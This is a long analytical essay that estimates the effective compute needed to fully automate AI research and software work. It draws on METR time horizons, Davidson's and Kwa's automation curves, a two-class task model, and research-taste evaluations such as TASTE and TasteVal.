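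Readers replied to Witkin that the slope of the trend matters more than its level. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

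This answers most of the complaint about sampling, but not Witkin's strongest point. He suspects that the errors grow with task length, because an expert may save far more time on a long task than on a short one. If so, the true doubling time is longer than METR's. A related possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

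Horizon estimates at the top of the range are especially fragile because there are few long tasks. When METR gave Opus 4.6 a perfect record on short tasks, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Cotra gives a simpler reason to believe that the progress was real. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

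Developers may also have trained their models on the test tasks or very similar ones. Witkin estimates that about a third of the original tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions. To test whether this mattered, METR removed every public task from the newer suite. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR attributed the drop to the model's strength on a few optimisation problems. Memorised answers therefore don't explain the trend. Training on the same kind of work might explain more of it, since the recent acceleration is, according to Epoch AI, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

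### Horizons in real work

The most serious challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's chart. For the same models, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

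Much of that last gap comes from Naam's projection. Naam projected 26.7 hours at 80% success from an index of benchmark scores, while METR measured 27 hours in November at 50% success. If the success rate falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6, METR's figure implies an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours. That is 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, while Naam's figure is 133 times as long.

Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon, so some of the remaining factor of 13 may reflect the requests rather than the models. Estimates of 80% horizons are also uncertain. Moss thinks METR's are about ten times too long because they ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, whereas METR's own alternative fits give horizons up to twice as long as those estimates.

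Even so, we should expect a large gap between tests and real work, because the test tasks are tidy. A factor of 13 is 3.7 doublings, or 1.2 OOM. Adding this to the earlier range of 0.9 to 3.1 OOM puts full automation of software work roughly 2 to 4 OOM beyond the best models of late 2026, at 2e31 to 3e33 effective FLOP. This is a rough estimate for the kind of work AI does best, and it would be too low if Naam is right that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

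### From a horizon to an automated share

To convert a model's time horizon into the share of a job it can automate, a forecaster also needs the lengths of the job's tasks. Kwa suggests combining the two as one way to estimate how fast automation rises with capability, perhaps with a correction for the gap between benchmarks and real work. The forecaster groups the job's hours by task length, finds the model's chance of success at each length, and averages those chances, weighted by hours.

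The programmer in the example below is hypothetical. The chances of success come from the logistic formula, with a horizon of 27 hours and a β of 0.6.

| Length of task | Share of working hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 35% | 79% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 54% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 31% |
| 500 hours | 5% | 15% |

The weighted average implies that the model would get 65% of the work right if it attempted everything, though somebody would still have to find the 35% it got wrong. If a task counts as automated only when the model succeeds at least 80% of the time, the share is 20%, because the success rate on three-hour tasks is slightly below 80%. Dividing the horizon by 13 to allow for real work reduces the 80% horizon to 12 minutes and the share to zero.

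Ten times as much effective compute would raise the horizon to about 230 hours. The weighted average would rise from 65% to 84%, but the share of work in tasks that pass the 80% threshold would rise from 20% to 80%. A forecaster using the stricter measure would see little automation for years, and then a great deal within a tenfold increase in effective compute.

This method works only where a task's length predicts its difficulty well. Nguyen and Fithian confirm that it does for METR's software tasks as a whole. But they also cite a study of a broad range of paid work in which human time predicted AI's success poorly, and METR found the same for tasks about understanding video. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with length at all. The table above would be close to meaningless for a designer or an architect, so we can't use horizons to estimate the automated share for the whole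 economy.

Where length does predict success, the spread of task lengths determines how much more compute it takes to automate a job's last tasks than its first. If all the tasks take between one and ten hours, the horizon crosses that range with about 1.1 orders of magnitude more compute. If they range from one minute to one year of work, the horizon has to double 17 times, which takes 5.5 orders of magnitude more compute at the recent pace.

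## Extending the automation curve to full automation

A measured share gives one point on the automation curve. To estimate the compute needed for full automation, a forecaster assumes a shape for the curve, shifts it along the compute axis until it passes through that point, and reads off the compute at which it reaches 100%. The estimate depends mostly on the curve's shape, which nobody has measured.

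Earlier forecasters based their estimates on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP also comes from this approach. Extrapolating from observed automation still requires a guess about current work, but that is easier to check than a guess about brains.

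### Davidson's curve, moved to fit the models of 2024

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a post from early 2025, did this with Davidson's curve. Its author estimated that companies could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put those models at 1e27 effective FLOP. Davidson's curve takes 6 OOM to go from 1% to 100%. If the share grows by the same factor with every OOM between 1% and 20%, the curve reaches 2.5% about 0.6 OOM after the 1% point, and 5.4 OOM remain:

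requirement = 1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32

The post gives the result as about 2e32, nearly 4 OOM below Davidson's 1e36.

The 2.5% is a guess, though the author had some evidence for it. In July 2024, METR found that leading models did software and research tasks about as well as a good researcher could in 30 minutes. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, that autumn's models matched people who had about four hours. Neither result measures a share of anyone's work. As a sanity check, the author estimates that a share of 1% should make AI worth about $500 a month to a researcher earning $500,000 a year, and suspects that researchers would pay more than that.

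The compute requirement is not very sensitive to the guessed share. On the same curve, a share of 1% in late 2024 gives a requirement of 1e33 and a share of 10% gives 3e31, a difference of 1.5 OOM.

The 2.5% share also doesn't match the curve, because it covers only AI research, while Davidson's requirement covers the whole economy, where he expects automation to come later. The post pairs a 20% share of AI research with a 6% share of all economic tasks. At that ratio, 2.5% of AI research corresponds to less than 1% of the economy, and the requirement for the economy is somewhat above 1e33.

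The author then entered the new requirement into the online version of Davidson's simulation, which had put full automation in 2040. Lowering the requirement to 2e32 moved the date to 2032. The author also raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, to match Epoch AI's estimates. That change alone moved the date to late 2034, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. At 1.08 OOM a year, growth of 5.3 OOM would take until the end of 2029. The simulation's date is about a year earlier because AI speeds up research toward the end.

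With both changes, going from 20% to 100% automation takes two to three years instead of four. The post calls this period "crunch time". Effective compute grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, with about three quarters of that growth in the year after full automation.

The post also sketches three scenarios, for which the author left the simulation and used a spreadsheet:

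| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automated in late 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Compute from 1% to 100% | 4.5 OOM | 6 OOM | 8 OOM |
| Yearly growth of physical compute | Stays at the current rate | Slows from 4× to 2.5× by 2029 | Slows from 4× to 1.5× in the early 2030s |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | Stays at 3× | About 3×, slowing later | 1.5× |
| Requirement | About 2e30 | 2e32 | 1e35 |
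| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | 2035 to 2036 |

The post doesn't state a compute requirement for the aggressive scenario. The 2e30 figure comes from shrinking Davidson's curve proportionally and shifting it to reach 10% automation at 1e27. The conservative scenario combines a flatter curve with much slower growth. The post calls this an "AI winter" in which developers spend far less than the trend suggests. The overall mean date is 2030.

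### How the scenarios have held up

In the central scenario, AI can automate 10% or more of AI research by the end of 2025, 20% to 30% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 100% by the end of 2028. Later estimates are higher. Kwa guessed 25% to 50% for January 2026, and METR's assessment of Anthropic implies roughly 40% to 80% for October.

We can't conclude that automation is ahead of schedule, because the two sets of estimates use different definitions. The post uses Davidson's test, which requires that AI be able to take over a task. The later estimates are based on how much faster people work with AI, so they include work that people direct and check. A stricter test could easily reduce the 41% to less than the 20% that the post expected by the end of this year.

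The forecast for the pace of research is easier to judge. In the central scenario, AI barely speeds up progress in 2026 and 2027, and the main acceleration comes in 2028, after the share passes 80%. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or 1.4 times by the measure that includes other developers. If either figure is right, a noticeable acceleration came earlier than the post expected.

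The aggressive and conservative scenarios have been less accurate. In the aggressive one, full automation arrives by the end of this month, but METR found in October that AI still couldn't handle the most important parts of model training on its own. In the conservative one, AI starts to speed up AI research significantly only in the early 2030s.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 follow-up by the same author, makes a similar error. It predicted that models with time horizons of about six months would probably speed up AI companies' research by a factor of around 2. METR's assessment found a speedup close to that when public models had horizons of 27 hours. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so the speedup came about five doublings of the time horizon early, which is about 1.7 OOM of effective compute at the recent pace. The follow-up gave a median of three years until full automation.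 It also expected time horizons to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became a large part of training costs, but METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far.

AI therefore seems to start helping with research at a lower level of capability than this author thought. That could mean full automation is also closer, or that the curve starts earlier and rises more slowly. A curve with an adjustable slope can represent either possibility.

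### Kwa's logistic curve

Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, which METR published in February 2026, uses such a curve. Kwa built it in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa's model covers only AI research.

The automated share *f* follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, rises fastest in the middle and flattens out below 100%:

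*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*₅₀/*E*)^*v*)

*E* is the effective compute of the best model, *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half of AI research, and *v* sets how steep the curve is. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the automated share divided by the remaining share. A 50% share has odds of 1, and an 80% share has odds of 4. On a logistic curve, every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds by 10^*v*.

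Kwa states the slope as 1/*v*, so a larger number means a flatter curve, and gives it a range of 1.5 to 4.2. At 1.5, each OOM multiplies the odds by 4.6. At 4.2 it multiplies them by only 1.7. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. (David Rein, one of the people he mentions, would start the range at 2.1.)

He chose a logistic partly because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 100%. It also fits the intuition that once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

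The rest of the model describes how software improves:

rate of change of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *L* is human labour and *C* is compute. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI automates half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute, and a higher β means further improvements get harder to find more quickly. Effective compute, *C* × *S*, determines the next value of *f*, and the loop repeats.

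Kwa starts in January 2026 with a share of 25% to 50%, which corresponds to researchers working 1.33 to 2 times as fast. Software improves fivefold a year at that point. The researchers' labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from doubling in 2030 to growing 25% a year by 2058. The remaining ranges are 0.3 to 1 for β, 0.8 to 1 for α and ζ combined, and 12% to 35% for labour's part of that total.

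The median simulation reaches a share of 99% in 2032 (late 2032 in Kwa's summary, mid-2032 in his list of results). In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

The slope and β affect the date most. Kwa finds that changing the slope alone delays 99% automation until 2036 only if 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, and that a β of 0.9 gives 2034. Only a combination of a flat curve and fast-diminishing returns therefore pushes the date beyond 2036. Labour's share of the exponents hardly matters, because labour and compute both grow quickly, but the same kind of exponent makes a huge difference when converting a measured acceleration into an automated share.

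Kwa deliberately made three conservative assumptions: AI never automates everything, people can't substitute automated work for the work that remains, and capability doesn't accelerate unless its inputs do. He also left out the possibility that AI's research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, could become superhuman and separately speed up progress. But one assumption in his formula favors faster progress. Unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which is impossible in the AI Futures Model.

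### The remaining distance in Kwa's model

Kwa reports dates, but his ranges also imply a distance in compute. Going from a share *f* to 99% means raising the odds from *f*/(1 − *f*) to 99, so:

remaining OOM = (1/*v*) × log₁₀(99 × (1 − *f*)/*f*)

For the ends and midpoints of his ranges, the distance from the best models of January 2026 is:

| Share in January 2026 | 1/*v* = 1.5 | 1/*v* = 2.85 | 1/*v* = 4.2 |
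|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 OOM | 7.0 OOM | 10.4 OOM |
| 37.5% | 3.3 OOM | 6.3 OOM | 9.3 OOM |
| 50% | 3.0 OOM | 5.7 OOM | 8.4 OOM |

The distance is therefore 3 to 10 OOM, with a midpoint a little above 6. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for most of the range. Doubling the starting share from 25% to 50% shortens the distance by 0.7 to 2 OOM, while going from the steepest slope to the flattest lengthens it by more than 5.

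These distances are measured from a moving starting point, and the model does not depend on an absolute figure for effective compute. Interpolating between the anchors for late 2024 and late 2026 puts the best models of January 2026 at about 1.5e28. From there, the midpoint implies a requirement of about 3e34, and the extremes imply 1.5e31 and 4e38.

At Kwa's initial growth rates, effective compute rises 13-fold a year, or 1.11 orders of magnitude. Growing by 6.3 orders of magnitude at that pace would take until late 2031. The simulated date is a little later, probably because compute growth slows after 2029.

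With the middle slope and 1.11 OOM of growth a year, the model projects that shares of 25% and 50% in January rise to 40% and 66% by October. That range is within the 40% to 80% that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies. Uplift is 1/(1 − *f*) in both estimates, so they use at least roughly the same definition. The agreement is only weak evidence for the model, because the ranges are so wide that a poor model could also have produced it.

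### Whether the curve reaches 100%

Davidson's curve reaches 100% at a finite amount of compute, while Kwa's never does. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) provides a model that helps explain why this difference matters. Korinek and Suh break work down into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to perform the task. In their model, technology automates every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The automated share is the fraction of tasks below the threshold, so the automation curve describes how tasks are distributed by complexity.

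The rising automation threshold eventually covers every task if there is a hardest one, but if the distribution of task difficulty has an endless tail, some work is always left for people. Korinek and Suh consider the compute needed to perform tasks rather than to train the model, but the same reasoning applies to both.

Near full automation, the unautomated share on Kwa's curve shrinks in proportion to *E*^−*v*. This is a Pareto tail, which Korinek and Suh also assume in their "business-as-usual" scenario. The tail never reaches zero, so the curve gives no single compute requirement for full automation. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 1/*v* OOM, and so does going from 99.9% to 99.99%. With the flattest slope in Kwa's range, each step takes 4.2 OOM, slightly more than Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% automation.

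A curve that ends seems more reasonable for a fixed list of tasks that people did for pay in 2020, because people do all of those tasks with brains of finite size. Korinek and Suh give the same reason for considering a hardest task. We can infer from this only that the curve ends, and the end could be a long way off.

The AI Futures Model falls in between. Its curve for coding is also logistic, but it levels off at 105%, and coding counts as fully automated when the curve crosses 100%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but it strongly affects the compute estimate. Suppose AI automates 41% of AI research at 1.4e29 effective FLOP and 1/*v* is 2.85. An ordinary logistic curve then reaches 99% at about 2e35 effective FLOP, while one with a 105% ceiling reaches 100% at about 2.5e33, nearly 2 OOM less. Present data can't distinguish the two curves.

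### One measurement on several curves

The 41% share is implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic if research compute grew in step with labour, and 1.4e29 is the central estimate of effective compute for late 2026. Both figures are uncertain, so the requirements below illustrate the effect of the curve's shape and are not forecasts.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* states that Davidson interpolates between the fixed points of his curve. Between 20% and 100%, the two obvious rules are to add 20 percentage points to the share with each OOM or to multiply it by about 1.5 with each OOM. The table shows the requirement under both rules and on a logistic curve with the middle slope. For the logistic curve, the requirement is the point where the share reaches 99%.

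| Share at 1.4e29 | Davidson, equal points per OOM | Davidson, equal factors per OOM | Logistic, 1/*v* = 2.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4e33 | 1.4e33 | 3.5e36 |
| 41% | 1.2e32 | 2.3e31 | 1.9e35 |
| 60% | 1.4e31 | 2.6e30 | 2.1e34 |
| 80% | 1.4e30 | 5.0e29 | 1.3e33 |

With a share of 41%, Davidson's curve puts the requirement for full automation at 2e31 or 1e32. The logistic puts it at 2e35 using the middle of Kwa's range for the slope, and at 2.4e32 and 1.6e38 using the ends. These estimates differ by a factor of up to several million, although they all assume the same share at the same level of compute. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the requirement by about 3 orders of magnitude on any of the three curves, which is a large effect but smaller than that of the curve's shape.

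The curve's shape also matters more as the automated share rises. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* favors a smoother curve, in which the share starts at 1.25% and doubles at equal intervals, but uses Davidson's because the choice made little difference. That was true in early 2025. Starting from 2.5% at 1e27, the smoother curve gives a compute requirement of 1.1e32, and the two versions of Davidson's give 2.5e32 and 7e32. Starting from 41% at 1.4e29, the smoother curve gives 2.3e30, which is a tenth of the requirement from one version of Davidson's curve and less than a fiftieth of the requirement from the other.

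The first row of the table may fit the economy as a whole. Davidson pairs automating 40% of research on chips and algorithms with automating 20% of all cognitive work, so a 41% share of AI research would put the economy at about 20%, the start of takeoff. The requirement would then be about 1.4e33, with the full 4 orders of magnitude still to go. Benchmarks outside software give little reason to think the economy has reached 20%, and if it hasn't, the requirement would be higher.

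### A curve through two measurements

With two measured shares at different levels of compute, a forecaster can calculate the slope instead of assuming it. On a logistic curve:

1/*v* = log₁₀(*E*₂/*E*₁) / log₁₀(odds₂/odds₁)

From 2.5% at 1e27 to 41% at 1.4e29, effective compute rose by 2.15 OOM, and the odds rose from 0.0256 to 0.695, a factor of 27, or 1.43 OOM. Dividing 2.15 by 1.43 gives a 1/*v* of 1.5, the steepest slope in Kwa's range. At that slope, reaching 99% requires another 1.5 × log₁₀(99/0.695), or 3.2 OOM, of effective compute, for a total of about 2.4e32.

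This is close to the 2e32 that the 2025 update found, and to the 1.2e32 from Davidson's curve with equal points per OOM. If we set the requirement in Davidson's curve to the update's 2e32, the curve predicts a share of 28% to 37% at 1.4e29, not far below 41%. A logistic with the middle slope fits the pair less well. Extended backward from 41% at 1.4e29, it gives a share of 11% in late 2024, slightly more than the aggressive scenario assumed.

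The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the result is very sensitive to both shares. The next table varies them:

| Share at 1.4e29 | 1% at 1e27 | 2.5% at 1e27 | 10% at 1e27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4e33 | 6e34 | 1e45 |
| 41% | 5e31 | 2.4e32 | 9e34 |
| 60% | 9e30 | 2.3e31 | 4e32 |
| 80% | 2e30 | 3e30 | 1.2e31 |

The update gave 1% to 10% as the plausible range for the share in late 2024. Going from the bottom to the top of that range changed the compute requirement by 1.5 OOM with Davidson's curve, and changes it by 3.3 OOM here, with the later share held at 41%. A higher 2024 share raises the requirement here because it means the curve has risen more slowly since then, whereas a higher share always lowers the requirement when there is only one measurement.

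The bottom and top rows also show when the method breaks down. If AI went from 10% to only 20% automation while effective compute grew 140-fold, the curve is so flat that the calculation gives a requirement of 1e45. We can conclude little from this number except that the fit doesn't give an achievable compute requirement.

For shares of 2.5% and 41%, the distance left to full automation, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, is always 1.5 times the distance between the two measurements. An error in the compute scale therefore changes the estimated requirement, which falls to 3e29 effective FLOP if the best models of late 2026 have only 1e28 and rises to 1e37 if they have 1e31. But if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the error doesn't change the estimated time remaining, which is 1.5 times the two years between the measurements, or about three years. A second measurement is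 therefore more useful to a forecaster who cares only about the date than to one who wants the compute requirement.

### Why the definition has to stay the same

The 2.5% and the 41% are based on different definitions of automation. If the definition behind the 41% is looser, part of the rise from 2.5% comes from the change in definition, and the fitted curve is too steep.

Suppose a lenient standard triples the measured odds, so that a measured 41% is really 19%. If the forecaster applied the same standard in both years, the true share in late 2024 was 0.9% instead of 2.5%. The odds still rose by a factor of 27, so the slope is right, but the true compute requirement is 1.2e33 instead of 2.4e32, an error of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If only the later measurement was lenient, the slope is also wrong, and the true requirement is about 1e35, an error of 2.7 orders of magnitude.

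A forecaster can use a debatable definition of automation as long as it stays the same. If the standard is too low in both years, the curve shifts sideways but its slope doesn't change, at least when the low standard multiplies the odds that a task counts as automated by a similar amount each year.

Using speedups for both dates shows how much this could matter. An uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, the median in METR's survey, implies a share of 23%. Multiplying it by the 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic gives 2.2, or a share of 55% in October 2026. If we place the models of March 2025 at 1.9e27, the slope is 3.1 and the requirement for full automation is about 1e35. With an early uplift of 1.1, the shares are 9% and 47%, the slope is 2.0 and the requirement is 1.7e33. Both results are well above 2.4e32. However, the survey and the assessment aren't a proper pair of measurements, since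 the survey covers a varied group of workers and the assessment covers a single company.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer. Its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Effective compute grew by only about 1.2 OOM in those 13 months, so the slope is 0.8, far steeper than Kwa's range allows, and the curve reaches 99% at about 8e30. The projects and the standard for accepting them stayed the same, but the agents' setup improved greatly, and the fit includes the gain from that setup in the effect of training compute.

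The slope is also easier to estimate when the measurements are further apart, because over less than one order of magnitude of growth, the uncertainty in each share is larger than the change between them. Kwa's guess for January 2026 ranges from 25% to 50%. Combined with 41% in late 2026, the 25% figure gives a reasonable slope of about 3.0, but the 50% figure would mean that AI had become less useful during the year.

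Kwa lists several ways to measure the slope directly, including repeated uplift studies, counts of the things AI automates each year, and comparisons between older and newer models on the same work. He also suggests combining time horizons with task lengths. This gives a 1/*v* of 2.2 for the hypothetical programmer's work, where ten times the effective compute raised the expected success rate from 65% to 84%. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his whole model on data from before 2026, because there was so little automation to measure.

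Comparing old and new models avoids much of that problem, because a researcher doesn't need records from 2024. Developers still have many of their older models, and a model's training compute doesn't change after its release. Researchers could give models released in different years the same tasks, tools and time, and have the same people judge the results. They would need at least three models to check whether the points lie on a logistic curve, because a logistic curve fits any two rising shares exactly.

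## Testing whether the remaining tasks are harder in kind

All these extrapolations depend on the assumption that the tasks AI can't do yet are like the ones it can, only further along the same curve, which may be false. Developers have improved models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer within minutes, and much paid work can't be checked that way. If the curve so far mostly describes checkable tasks, it may be of little use for estimating how much compute the others need.

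### Checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program thousands of times a day, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, but it points out that AI companies deliberately targeted those fields and warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

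Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the answers. These are mostly the kinds of work that developers could also train models on, so a forecaster who relies on benchmarks will overestimate the share of other work that models can do.

But checkability can't be the whole explanation. A computer scores WeirdML too, and Epoch AI found no acceleration there. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for WeirdML's tight limits, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed an acceleration. OpenAI's internal results are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Inference code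 is easy to test for correct output and required speed.

So whether developers have trained models on a kind of work may matter more than whether a computer can check it, and automatic checking may only make that training easier. The difference between kinds of work would then be less permanent, because developers could pay experts to grade what a computer can't.

### A model with two classes of tasks

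Suppose 90% of tasks, weighted by value, follow one automation curve, and the other 10% follow a curve of the same shape that lies *d* OOM further along the compute scale. The automated share is then:

share = 0.9 × *g*(*E*) + 0.1 × *g*(*E*/10^*d*)

Here *E* is effective compute and *g* is the curve for the ordinary tasks. Full automation includes the hard tasks, so it requires 10^*d* times as much effective compute as the ordinary tasks do.

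On Davidson's curve with equal percentage points per OOM, and with an automated share of 41% at 1.4e29 effective FLOP, full automation requires 1.2e32 effective FLOP if there is a single class of tasks. If a tenth of tasks lie *d* OOM further along, the requirement rises to about 1e33 for *d* = 1, 7.5e34 for *d* = 3, or 7e36 for *d* = 5. The increase is slightly less than *d* OOM because AI must be able to do 45% of the ordinary tasks to account for the same 41% share.

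Faster progress on the ordinary tasks alone does not lower the compute requirement for full automation. If a new method automated all of them but did nothing for the hard tenth, the requirement with a *d* of 3 would still be 7.5e34.

The next table projects that case forward, assuming that effective compute grows 12-fold a year and that AI doesn't speed up research. The last column gives the hard tasks' share of the work that AI still can't do.

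| | Automated share, one class | Automated share, hard tenth | Labour uplift, hard tenth | Hard tasks in remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 41% | 41% | 1.7 | 17% |
| Late 2027 | 63% | 61% | 2.6 | 24% |
| Late 2028 | 84% | 83% | 5.7 | 41% |
| Late 2029 | 100% | 95% | 20 | 100% |

For two years, the automated shares with and without the hard tenth differ by no more than 2 percentage points, far less than anyone can measure. Yet with the hard tenth, full automation requires about 600 times as much compute and comes more than two and a half years later. So a forecaster can't find out whether the hard class exists by measuring the overall share more carefully.

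The hard class also limits how much AI can speed people up. As long as AI can do none of the hard tasks, the automated share can't exceed 90%, and under Amdahl's law the labour uplift stays below tenfold. The uplift in the table passes tenfold only because AI begins to do hard tasks and can do half of them by late 2029. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and unchanged research compute, a tenfold labour uplift would make AI progress about 3.5 times as fast, so progress could speed up a lot even if AI could do none of the hard tasks.

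The limit is higher if people can replace hard tasks with automated ones. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it rises from 10 to 100.

If only 1% of tasks were hard, instead of 10%, the limit on labour uplift would be 100 times instead of 10 times. Full automation would still need almost as much compute, because that depends mainly on how distant the hard tasks are.

A logistic curve behaves differently because it already has a long tail. With the middle slope from Kwa's range and a 99% threshold, moving a tenth of tasks 3 OOM further along raises the requirement by less than 1 OOM. Adding the full *d* to an estimate from such a curve would count much of the tail twice.

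### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 tests included work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A count of useful designs can't distinguish models that almost succeeded from models that came nowhere close, since it would be zero for both. METR's more detailed ratings now put newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Effective compute grew by roughly 1 OOM in that year. If 1 OOM is enough to produce that improvement, designing evaluations may be only a little behind other research work. But these are verbal ratings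 of a single task, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The results on choosing between research proposals are worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

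This is the best evidence for a separate class of tasks, because newer models did no better. However, the test is small, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE scores models against expert preferences instead of realised outcomes. When a model picks the proposal experts liked less, it may have poor judgement, or the experts may have been wrong. Somebody would have to carry out the projects to find out which.

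*IdeaTaste* (2026) is a much larger study with a similar weakness. It compares more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with papers by human researchers in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The agents' proposals matched the human papers much less than those papers matched each other. The agents were better at identifying the directions a field was working on than at turning a direction into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. A good idea that nobody in the field had tried would count against an agent, so the test can't distinguish originality from bad taste.

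### Experiments without a visible score

Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the problem by measuring results. In TasteVal, the model under test designs and interprets experiments, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so the model's coding skill has little effect on the comparison. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

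They score a model by its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's compute ÷ model's compute, for the same result

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

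A model that beats experts at choosing experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that research judgement as a whole is out of reach. But TasteVal gives the model a clear score to improve, usually within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that hid both the score and how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. In almost every run the models built their own tests to replace the missing score, though Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

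These results give a rough estimate of *d* for this kind of task. Hiding the score set the models back by 1.0 to 1.3 doublings. At one doubling every 3 months, and with effective compute growing by 1.08 OOM a year, that setback equals only 0.3 to 0.4 OOM. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the wide intervals are consistent with a penalty of about 0.7 OOM or more. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the models, because the human experts could see the score.

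Both models lost about half their advantage when the score was hidden. If progress on unscored work were much slower, the newer model should have lost a larger share than the older one. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that they have no evidence of a different doubling time. This suggests that hiding the score sets models back a few months without changing their rate of progress.

Some parts of the work look harder. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models are also improving slowly at predicting an experiment's result before running it. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows, and on the current trend would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

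Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions to look for new ideas, and it found none with a structural component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this doesn't by itself show a limit specific to AI. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined existing parts and 8% modified a part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to need a new idea.

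TasteVal doesn't test how well the experimenter chooses a problem or works without quick feedback, and both matter for the objection. Even when the score is hidden, the model can get quick feedback by testing its work on its own data. Nobody has yet run a comparable test in which it takes months to learn whether each decision was right.

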